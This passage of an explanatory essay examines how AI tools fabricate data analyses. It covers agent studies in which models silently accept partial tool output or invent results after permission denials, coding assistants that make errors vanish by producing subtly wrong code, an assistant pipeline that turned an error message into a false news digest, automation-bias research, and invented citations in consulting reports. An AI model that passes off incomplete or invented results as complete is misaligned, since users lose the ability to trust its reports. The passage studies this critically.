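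Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The false sales total of $32,000 arose this way, because nothing in the rows the agent received suggested that a third of the revenue was missing.

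When a call visibly and persistently failed, agents that repeated it at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This is the opposite of what one might expect if agents fabricated out of something like frustration after many failed attempts. Retrying may not be what reduces fabrication, since the faults that provoke the most retries are also the hardest to mistake for data. Another of the researchers' tests fits the explanation better. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, though the share of right answers hardly changed. Without that reasoning, an agent has less chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

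Much of the 38.3% is probably incomplete data passed off as complete, which the study also grades as fabricated, so the results are better evidence about silent failures in general than about invented data. The 15.3% after a permission denial may be closer to fabrication in the narrow sense, because the blocked call returned no data, although an agent could also have mishandled data from another source. The 15.3% is also a reason for caution about the first premise, because even an unmistakable error did not always stop the agent, and a user who sees only the final answer would not know about the error.

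The agents were also not the strongest available. Two were versions of Llama 3.1, an old model by 2026 standards, and a third was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. The researchers used stronger models to supervise and grade the agents. DeepSeek-V4, which reached the right answer most often, fabricated in only 5.5% of its runs overall, but in 27.2% when the data were partial. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs. A better model may well fabricate less, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee it. The checks the researchers added also helped least with partial data, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

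An AI tool can also remove an error message that correctly reported a problem. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a January 2026 guest article in IEEE Spectrum by Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its table. No change to the code could supply the missing data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks to the program. Twiss argues that coding assistants have since moved from obvious failures, such as crashes, towards code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

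At the clinic, the file might lack the column that records which message each patient received. A tool could avoid the error by using the column for the clinic's two sites instead. The program would run and draw two bars, and the manager would think they showed the results for messages A and B.

Twiss's test is weak evidence of a trend. It was small and used one deliberately impossible task, and newer models have since come out. Asking a model to fix a bug also encourages it to make the error disappear. The article's wider claim that quality has been slipping is based partly on impressions from using the assistants.

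### How an encoding bug became a "platform crisis"

Kaynar and colleagues created their faults on purpose, whereas *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records faults that occurred by themselves in a personal-assistant system in daily use. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising saved notes overnight, and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing, or had failed, while every automated indicator showed that it was working. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks raised no alarm during most of them. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures.

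One incident turned an error message into a news story:

1. A note that the system had collected from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character crashed a program as it was writing a request to a language model, so the request went out incomplete.
3. The receiving software rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", which means that it could not read the request.
4. A logging function printed this error to the same channel that the next program read for its data.
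5. That program stored the error messages as if they were summaries of the notes.
6. A second language model, which had the job of finding common themes in the summaries, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
7. The system sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into a false output that is coherent and fits the context. Wu considers it worse than gray failure, which only deprives the monitor of a signal, because a fail-plausible system gives the human reader a false signal.

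The third step produced an error message that gave a cause, but the work continued because the next program accepted any text as data. In ordinary software, an error often stops the work by accident. If a program that adds up revenue receives the words "Bad JSON" where it expects a number, it will usually crash too. A language model can continue from any text, including an error message, so a pipeline that includes a model loses this protection unless someone builds it back in. The most important repair in Wu's system was a small change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel, where no program would read them as data.

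Wu's record shows that silent failures can last a long time, but it doesn't show that fabrications last longer than other kinds. Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabrication, and Wu's summary gives their duration as hours to days. One of the four did pass casual inspection for weeks, after a fallback procedure filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the language model had written it successfully. The 60-day failure involved no fabrication; a backup could not write to its disk.

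The study also has more basic limits. All the incidents come from one system. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build and run it, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu offers the public project files as a way to check the numbers. Obvious crashes were routine and left no comparable records, so the study can't compare how long silent and obvious failures lasted. The data also omit failures that nobody had found by the end, which may include the longest-lasting ones. The 70% reflects an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

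### Errors that go missing

This argument assumes that an error message reaches somebody, and often it doesn't. Programs discard errors or pass them on without the details that would make them useful. A reported failure that nobody reads or understands may be no better in practice than a silent one.

Wu's records support this objection. For two days in a row, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means little more than that one server got a bad response from another. The system had switched to a backup provider of language models, and other jobs had used up that provider's free allowance during the day. The provider's original error included this explanation, but the first program to receive it wrapped it in a general 502 error, the second never read the contents, and the third kept only the number and the standard phrase. Each step was reasonable alone,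 but together they left the owner with nothing to act on, so Wu counts this as a silent failure.

Other errors disappeared completely. The system's daily audit counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that everything was in order when many checks had crashed. During a nine-hour outage, three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter blocked an emergency message. When investigators searched for the cause of the 60-day backup failure, the operating system denied their diagnostic tools access. The tools returned empty results, which the investigators recorded as normal.

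The objection limits the first premise. If a program discards an error before anyone sees it, the failure is silent and can do as much damage as a fabricated analysis.

The diluted 502 message no longer showed the cause of the failure, but it still stopped the work. The owner knew there was no digest, and at worst lost two digests and some time looking for the reason. If a language model had written a digest from the error text instead, the owner would have had false news and no reason to look. In the formula, dilution raises E, the harm from an honest failure, because the repair takes longer. It doesn't cause L, the loss from acting on a false result.

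Even when an error is swallowed, somebody may notice that the result is missing. One of the complaints that exposed failures in Wu's system was that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. People notice a missing result only if they are waiting for it, and such a complaint would not have exposed the audit, which reported success every day. But the clinic manager is waiting for her chart, so she would ask what had happened to it even if the tool returned nothing and gave no explanation.

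## Why users, and non-experts most of all, accept a false analysis

The clinic manager would notice a missing chart, but she may well miss a fabricated one. She may not check it, because she trusts it or is busy. Or she may check it carefully and find nothing wrong, because she lacks the knowledge or the records that would expose it. A warning or a bonus might get her to check if she is unwilling, but neither will help if she can't tell a real analysis from a false one.

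### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and they distinguish two mistakes it leads to. A person makes an *error of commission* by following a machine's wrong advice, and an *error of omission* by missing a problem because the machine did not point it out.

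Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which students performed a simulated flying task that required them to watch instruments and respond to events. Some also had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students were more likely to miss it than students working without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it even though their fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

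The fabricated chart could lead the clinic manager to make both errors. Switching every patient to message B would be an error of commission, and failing to discover that her file is damaged, because the tool gave no warning, would be an error of omission.

Automation bias is related to *complacency*, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. A pilot who stops glancing at a gauge is complacent even if no machine has given him advice. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people divide their limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot on their minds. On this account, a manager might accept the chart because she has a waiting room full of patients, not because she is gullible.

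Researchers often measure automation bias by counting cases in which a person has the right answer, sees a wrong one from a machine and switches to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, traces this measure to a 2012 review. The measure is clear, but it leaves out everybody who had no answer to begin with. That includes the clinic manager, who asked the tool which message works better because she didn't know.

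### Checking a figure with the answer on the screen

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check an AI's figures when checking is about as easy as it could be. They recruited 2,784 Americans online and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and planted errors like those that language models had made on similar tables.

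They also randomly varied three conditions. Half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Half saw three wrong figures at the start, and the rest saw three right ones. Half were offered a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they finished in the most accurate tenth.

Participants who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than those who only had to click "incorrect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. But the first group also raised fewer false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the second. The extra work made people more inclined to accept a figure without making their judgements worse overall, but only the missed errors matter when the analysis is fabricated.

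Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen the AI get all three wrong were no more alert afterwards. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than the sceptics.

The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply definitions they had been taught, even though those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, which seems to fit Beck and colleagues' suggestion that the task's difficulty may have limited performance more than motivation did. The researchers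 add that the bonus may have been too small, or too hard to win, to change behaviour.

Every participant had the true figure on the same screen as the AI's. The clinic manager has only the chart.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Online workers have little at stake, so experiments with professionals are a better guide to how people behave at work. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The physicians then saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

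The model helped them overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases a physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Nearly all of those 17 had one thing in common:

| Physician's view of the citations behind the wrong answer | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports it | 23 | 8 (35%) |
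| None supports it | 25 | 23 (92%) |

The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so the experiment can't show that the citations changed their minds. A physician who already doubted her answer may have read the sources more generously. Still, the physicians looked for evidence and mostly resisted when they found none, so they were not deferring blindly.

It was also a sensible rule, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw at least one supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Support was a good sign of a correct answer because the sources existed independently of the model. A fabricated analysis has no such independent support. The tool made up the clinic manager's two percentages along with the recommendation they seem to support.

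Other medical studies report similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than normal. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often than their seniors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often failed to improve, or got worse, after they saw a model's biased answer, and showing them the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. The size of that effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to about 6,900.

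### Evidence that people resist

Not every experiment finds automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The count is slightly unreliable, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

Of the ten studies that found automation bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task that was not part of their job. The other three gave experts a task from their own work and found a much weaker bias. Four further studies also gave experts a task from their own work and found no bias.

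Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. This seriously challenges the premise that people tend to trust finished results, since the clinic manager does have a reason. But experts doing their own work differ from online workers in both caring about the result and knowing enough to judge it, and the comparison can't show which of these protects them. The manager cares about missed appointments and knows her clinic, but she doesn't analyse data for a living, so she has only part of the experts' protection. Counting studies also gives a small study that failed to detect an effect the same weight as a large one that found it.

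In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public first identified something themselves and could then change their answer after seeing an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, which the public did in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. If that pattern held everywhere, users would more often reject a good analysis than act on a false one.

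That finding probably doesn't hold for the clinic manager, because the participants had already committed to an answer that the advice had to change, whereas she has no answer in mind when she sees the fabricated chart. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI's recommendation when they see it before they have formed a view. The manager could therefore write down which message she expects to do better, and by how much, before she opens the report. A large difference from her estimate would then at least make her look again, though a small one would not.

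### Does a chart persuade by itself?

A bar chart looks more scientific than a sentence, and Tal and Wansink argued in 2014 that this look is itself persuasive. Their participants read a short text about a drug said to reduce colds. About 97% of those who also saw a simple graph, which added no new information, believed that the drug worked, compared with about 68% of those who read only the text.

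Dragicevic and Jansen tried to replicate the result in four experiments with 623 participants in total, published in 2018. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. If the chart did anything, it slightly improved people's understanding of how well the drug worked. These experiments were larger than the earlier ones, so there is little reason to believe that a chart makes a claim people have already read much more persuasive.

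This removes one popular explanation of why people accept fabricated analyses, but most of the danger remains. Both teams compared the same information with and without a chart, whereas at the clinic the information itself is false. If the tool had written "patients missed 18% of appointments after message A and 11% after message B" without a chart, the manager would have had the same reason to choose message B.

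### Confident wording and explanations

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that users confuse a polished style with reliability, partly because language models state invented content as fluently as facts. They draw on other people's research and did not test the claim themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but says none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

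Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked people to rate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on surface features such as fluency and structure and let well-written errors pass. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Because both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, the study can't isolate the effect of style. An experiment that Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite comes closer to isolating it. When an AI hedged its answers in the first person, users trusted it less and answered more accurately.

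Irons and colleagues tested whether it helps to give users an explanation of an AI's answer. They recruited 162 members of the American public and showed them answers that an AI had extracted from three articles, such as where a conservation study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had created the wrong answers by asking a language model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and editing them to match the style of the right ones. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect with one of three aids: the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model.

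Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, which makes the explanations look harmless. But the average hides a large difference in which mistakes people made. If d is the share of wrong answers that participants caught, and exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2d − 1)

where acceptance is the share of all answers that participants marked as correct. Solving for d gives the last column below.

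| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy (%) | Acceptance (%) | Wrong answers caught (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 74 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 81 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 40 |

People given the explanation accepted almost every answer, so they scored well on the 70% that were right and missed most of the wrong ones. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they trusted the AI more. The gap was widest for lists and summaries, which take more work to verify than a place name.

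It was reasonable for these participants to trust the explanation, given what they knew. They could not open the article, so they had only the explanation to judge by. The researchers had also told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, but often argued for it.

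The clinic manager is in much the same position. Below her chart, a paragraph may explain that patients respond to message B because it makes the cost of a missed appointment concrete. That explanation would be just as sensible if no patient had ever received message B. Three rows from the attendance file would be far more useful to her, but a tool that never opened the file would have to make them up.

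### Business users, warned and paid to find flaws

The most relevant test of ability is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), which gave AI-written data analyses to the kind of people who use such tools. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional programming or data science experience. Of the 26 professionals who reported their habits, 18 used tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data.

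In the first survey, ten participants each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television maker. The language model Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code. The participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary. Every analysis had at least one flaw known to the researchers.

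Virk and Liu tried hard to motivate participants to check the AI's work. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before judging them, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8.

They still did not find any flaw consistently. Across the 80 readings they reported 79 flaws, about one per analysis, and many of these were spotted by a single person. Nobody noticed some of the flaws that could have led directly to a bad decision. Several of the misses had little to do with statistics:

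- The AI was asked why sales peaked suddenly on certain dates, and it did not consider holidays. Most of the marketing professionals missed this.
- When it was asked how to maximise sales, it never considered raising a factor such as advertising above its past level. All ten missed this.
- It was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and it tried only $1,000. Five of the ten caught this.

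Participants were better at spotting a step that was wrong than one that was missing. Some objected to things that were fine, such as one who wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice. Others saw that they had no way to judge. A chief marketing officer, shown a "mean squared error" of about 134 million as proof that one model was better than another, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results."

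In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the analyses easier to judge. Eighteen new participants read four analyses divided into clear steps and four more that also listed two alternatives to each step. The clear steps helped with the pricing flaw, which eight of nine people caught, but only four of nine caught it when the alternatives were added. The alternatives were technical and seem to have distracted people from a simple mistake. On four of the other tasks, though, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. With nine or ten people in each group, chance alone could produce differences this large, so the layout results are at best a hint.

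The main result is firmer because it doesn't depend on comparing small groups. Motivated people with relevant experience, who knew that the AI made mistakes, missed many of them. Virk and Liu argue that this happened because it is hard to apply what one knows to an unfamiliar technical method, and that overconfidence can't explain it. Unwillingness may still have played some part, since several participants showed little interest in methods and wanted a visual summary with recommendations. People might also do better with their own company's data.

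The experiment tested flawed methods applied to real input, not invented data, and it used a model that was already old in 2025. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But invented data would be harder to detect. The flaws in the experiment were visible in the text, where a careful reader could discover that the AI had tried only one price. The clinic's report would describe comparing the share of missed appointments after each message, which is the right method, so even a reader who could find every flaw in Virk and Liu's eight analyses would find nothing wrong with it.

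### What experience adds

If non-experts can't detect false results, an expert could check them. An experiment on mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, tested how reliable such a check is. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

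| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misjudged more than half the images. The experiment does not measure how often this happens in hospitals, where an AI product that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long. It also does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, and Beck and colleagues found no effect from a similar run of three.

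The radiologists read such images for a living and had this one in front of them. Their expertise helped because a wrong suggestion conflicted with something they could see. A statistician looking at the clinic's chart would see no such conflict. She could ask how many patients each bar represents, or whether the two groups were comparable, but a tool that invented the percentages can also invent the answers. Her main advantage over a non-expert is that she is more likely to ask for the data and the code.

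### What a plausibility check can and can't catch

For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in eight countries who make data visualisations professionally about how they use language models. Most said they did not fully trust the models. Several had come across invented data. One said that a model "starts inventing data, it starts adding data, and it sounds really good", and another had seen data points that were not in the dataset.

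However, a user can distrust an analysis without checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly define overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. The practitioners described a range of checks, and the most common was to look for anything that seemed off, which one of them called "the sniff test". The last column below applies each check to the clinic's chart.

| Check | Practitioners who mentioned it (of 18) | Would it expose the fabricated chart? |
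|---|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | 8 | Only if the figures look odd |
| Spot-check a few data points | 5 | Yes, if she compares them with the clinic's own records |
| Check the minimum, maximum or average | 5 | Yes, if she computes them from the source |
| Run the code | 4 | No, because the code runs without an error |
| Compare with the raw data | 3 | Yes |
| Ask the same or another model to check | 3 | Perhaps, if that model opens the file |
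| Read the code | 2 | Yes, if she can recognise made-up rows |

The practitioners described their own habits in open interviews, so someone who did not mention the raw data may still look at it. Spivak and colleagues warn against treating the counts as estimates for the profession. The counts still suggest that even professionals often begin with a check that a convincing fabrication will pass. Reading the code is also difficult, because many tools show the chart without the code behind it and some of the practitioners do not program.

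The sniff test catches only crude fabrications. If the tool had filled its table by marking each appointment as kept or missed with equal probability, the chart would have shown patients missing about 50% of appointments after both messages, and the manager would have known at once that something was wrong. But a language model can easily produce figures in the normal range. Fabrications that resemble real results pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that an analysis is real.

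Checking whether a report's figures look plausible does little to screen out fabrications. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 reports are fabricated. Suppose the manager rejects any report with a rate of missed appointments below 5% or above 30%, and that 99% of the genuine reports and 95% of the fabricated ones pass this check. She rejects about 10 genuine reports and one fabricated one. Of the 989 that pass, 19 are fabricated, or 1.9%, compared with 2% before the check. If she instead compared a few rows of each report with the clinic's records, and this exposed 18 of the 20 fabrications, two of the remaining 982 reports would be fabricated, or 0.2%.

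The manager can judge a chart's plausibility better if she knows something more specific. Suppose she remembers from the monthly accounts that patients missed 9% of all appointments over the six months. The chart can't be right, because it shows 18% after one message and 11% after the other, and the overall rate can't be lower than both. Noticing this takes no training in statistics, and an outside expert who had never seen the accounts would miss it. If she remembers a figure of 14%, however, it is consistent with the chart.

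Either way, she has checked only the general level of missed appointments. Her decision depends on the difference between the messages, and she has no independent knowledge of that. People commission an analysis because they don't know the answer, so their sense of what is plausible tends to be weakest on the point they asked about. If the chart had shown message A ahead by the same margin, she would probably have found that plausible too, perhaps reasoning that patients dislike being lectured about costs.

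The manager could find out in less than a minute that the analysis was made up by trying to open the attendance file herself. It would fail to open, and she would know that the tool could not have counted anything in it. This takes no knowledge of statistics or programming, but it would have to occur to her that the tool might not have read the file, and a chart with two precise percentages gives her no reason to suspect that.

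## How a false result enters reports and outlasts its correction

Suppose the manager never tries to open the file. She copies the tool's main finding onto a slide for a staff meeting, and others copy it from there. Each person shortens it a little, as people normally do when they quote a result. The drop from 18% to 11% becomes "39%" because seven points is 39% of 18.

| Where the figure appears | How it reads | What the reader can no longer see | Who appears to stand behind it |
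|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Patients missed 18% of appointments after message A and 11% after message B | The code, if the tool hides it | An AI tool |
| Slide | Message B cuts missed appointments by 39% | The two rates and the name of the file | The clinic manager |
| Health group's annual report | A trial at one of our clinics cut missed appointments by almost 40% | That an AI tool produced the figure | The health group |
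| Newspaper | Reminders that mention cost cut no-shows by 40%, study finds | That the "study" covered a single clinic | The newspaper and the health group |
| Consultant's report | Research shows that cost reminders cut no-shows by 40% | Whom to ask about it | A consulting firm |

Nobody in this chain means to mislead anyone, but each copy leaves out part of the figure's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and how someone computed it. A person who sees the chat can ask for the code or try the file, and a person who sees the slide can ask the manager, but the consultant's readers don't know which clinic to call.

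Meanwhile, the figure looks better supported than it did in the chat. Readers assume that a health group checks its annual report, and anyone who finds the figure in several places may count each as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that cost reminders work much better than ordinary ones, and that a favourable report is four times as likely if they do. One report should raise her estimate to 50%, and three independent reports should raise it to 94%. If all three repeat the same fabricated chart, her estimate should still be 20%.

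An error message would not get past the first row. The manager might tell the meeting that the file wouldn't open, but nobody would put that in an annual report as a finding. An error message did lead to the false story about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", but only because a language model rewrote it as news.

### EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes

A published figure followed a similar route in 2025. Late that year, EY Canada, a member firm of the accounting and consulting group Ernst & Young, released a report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, traced one of the report's sources. A blog post on Financial IT, a British financial technology site, had claimed that more than $200 billion in loyalty points goes unused each year, citing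 a 2022 report by the consulting firm McKinsey that does not exist. Six months later, EY's report also put the value of unredeemed points at $200 billion and listed the same McKinsey title among its sources.

A careful reader could have spotted a problem without looking up the source. EY's summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and put the unused share at 30% to 50%. If $200 billion were unused, the total would have to be at least $400 billion.

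The Canberra Times then referred to EY's report in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers, though GPTZero does not specify which claims the article repeated. GPTZero also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take to detect loyalty fraud, and all three answers drew on the report. A reader of those answers would have been at least two steps away from EY's list of sources.

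GPTZero published its findings on 14 May 2026. EY removed the report and, according to The Indian Express, promised to review how it came to publish it.

News coverage of the withdrawal then introduced new errors. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* gives GPTZero's count as 16 invented citations out of 27 (59%). GPTZero's press release also called the report "72% AI-generated", which is a different measure. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported that more than 70% of the citations were AI-generated and either made up or wrong, apparently merging the two figures. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* put the unredeemed points at US$200 million, a thousandth of the original amount. Journalists made these errors even in stories about bad sourcing, so a false figure will probably change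 before anyone can trace it to its source by searching for the exact number.

### KPMG's report and South Africa's draft policy

On 28 October 2025, KPMG, like EY one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report on companies' use of AI agents (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1563*, 2026). GPTZero published an investigation of the report on 12 June 2026. KPMG had withdrawn it by the next day (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026), seven and a half months after publishing it.

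The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 roughly matched a real source but got its title wrong, and sometimes its author or date. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

More seriously, many of the real sources did not support KPMG's claims. GPTZero checked the 33 sources it could identify against the case studies that cited them. According to its table, 12 supported the case study, seven supported part of it and 14 did not. One case study described a Japanese railway using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but its source was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

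According to Constantin, the Swiss bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service complained to the Financial Times that KPMG's case studies had misdescribed how they use AI. By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had repeated claims from the report, including that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it later that month. iAfrica reports that the civil rights group Article One said AI had invented at least six of the 67 sources in the draft's bibliography. Solly Malatsi, the responsible minister, said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. If six of the 67 sources were false, a spot check of five chosen at random would have had about a 62%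 chance of missing them all.

These cases involve invented citations and unsupported statistics, but none is known to involve an invented dataset, so they are not strictly fabricated analyses. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has confirmed how much KPMG relied on AI. The cases are still useful evidence about the later steps in the chain, because a newspaper that repeats a consulting firm's figure doesn't check whether a citation or a dataset supports it.

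GPTZero's commercial interest is a reason to read its findings carefully. The company claims its citation checker is more than 99% accurate, according to Fortune (2026), but concedes that the tool wrongly flags real citations more often than it misses bad ones, because it flags anything it can't verify online. For the EY report, an employee confirmed the results by hand. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* notes that the Financial Times verified the findings on the KPMG report. The four organisations' objections are stronger evidence than any detection tool's results.

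People also misreport sources without AI. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all. The rate in KPMG's report was 14 out of 33, or 42%, but GPTZero noticed that report because its citations looked suspicious, so we can't generalize from it to other consulting reports.

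### Retracted trials in medical reviews

It's hard to measure how far a consulting report's claims have spread, because many of its readers never cite it. Records are better in medicine. A *systematic review* collects the studies on a medical question, and a *meta-analysis* pools their results into a single estimate. Committees of doctors use both to write treatment guidelines. If a study is found to be unreliable, the journal can *retract* it to tell readers to stop relying on it.

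In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (the VITALITY study), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,330 retracted randomised trials through this system. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from 312 of the trials. These reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. The researchers could reproduce 3,902 of them, and recalculated each result without the retracted trials.

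| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (%) |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4 |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0 |
| At least one of these | 20.6 |
| Both of these | 3.9 |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7 |

About four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results. Those that pooled few studies were more likely to change. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more.

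Xu and colleagues then searched for guidelines that had used the most seriously affected reviews. They found 68 such reviews and 157 guideline documents that summarised evidence from them. One of the reviews had pooled eight trials to see whether droperidol, a drug against nausea after surgery, causes dizziness. Journals later retracted all eight, which left no evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review stated that the safety of such drugs was "well established" and referred to "valid meta-analyses".

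The 157 is not a count of wrong recommendations, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result, as happened in another of the study's examples. But the search covered only guidelines in English and missed any that relied directly on a retracted trial.

The study also can't show that every changed result had been wrong. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis, even a sound one, can change the result's significance because less data remains. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison, but they found that results changed about as often when journals had retracted the trials for reasons unrelated to the data. This suggests that some of the changes came from having less data, rather than from removing false data.

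Their summary that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average holds only for the 312 trials that entered any meta-analysis. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.6 reviews, because more than three-quarters of them never entered a meta-analysis. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a later review, wrongly attributes the contamination to all 1,330.

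### How citation can make a weak claim look strong

A claim can also gain acceptance through repetition when the evidence for it is mixed. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscles and damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

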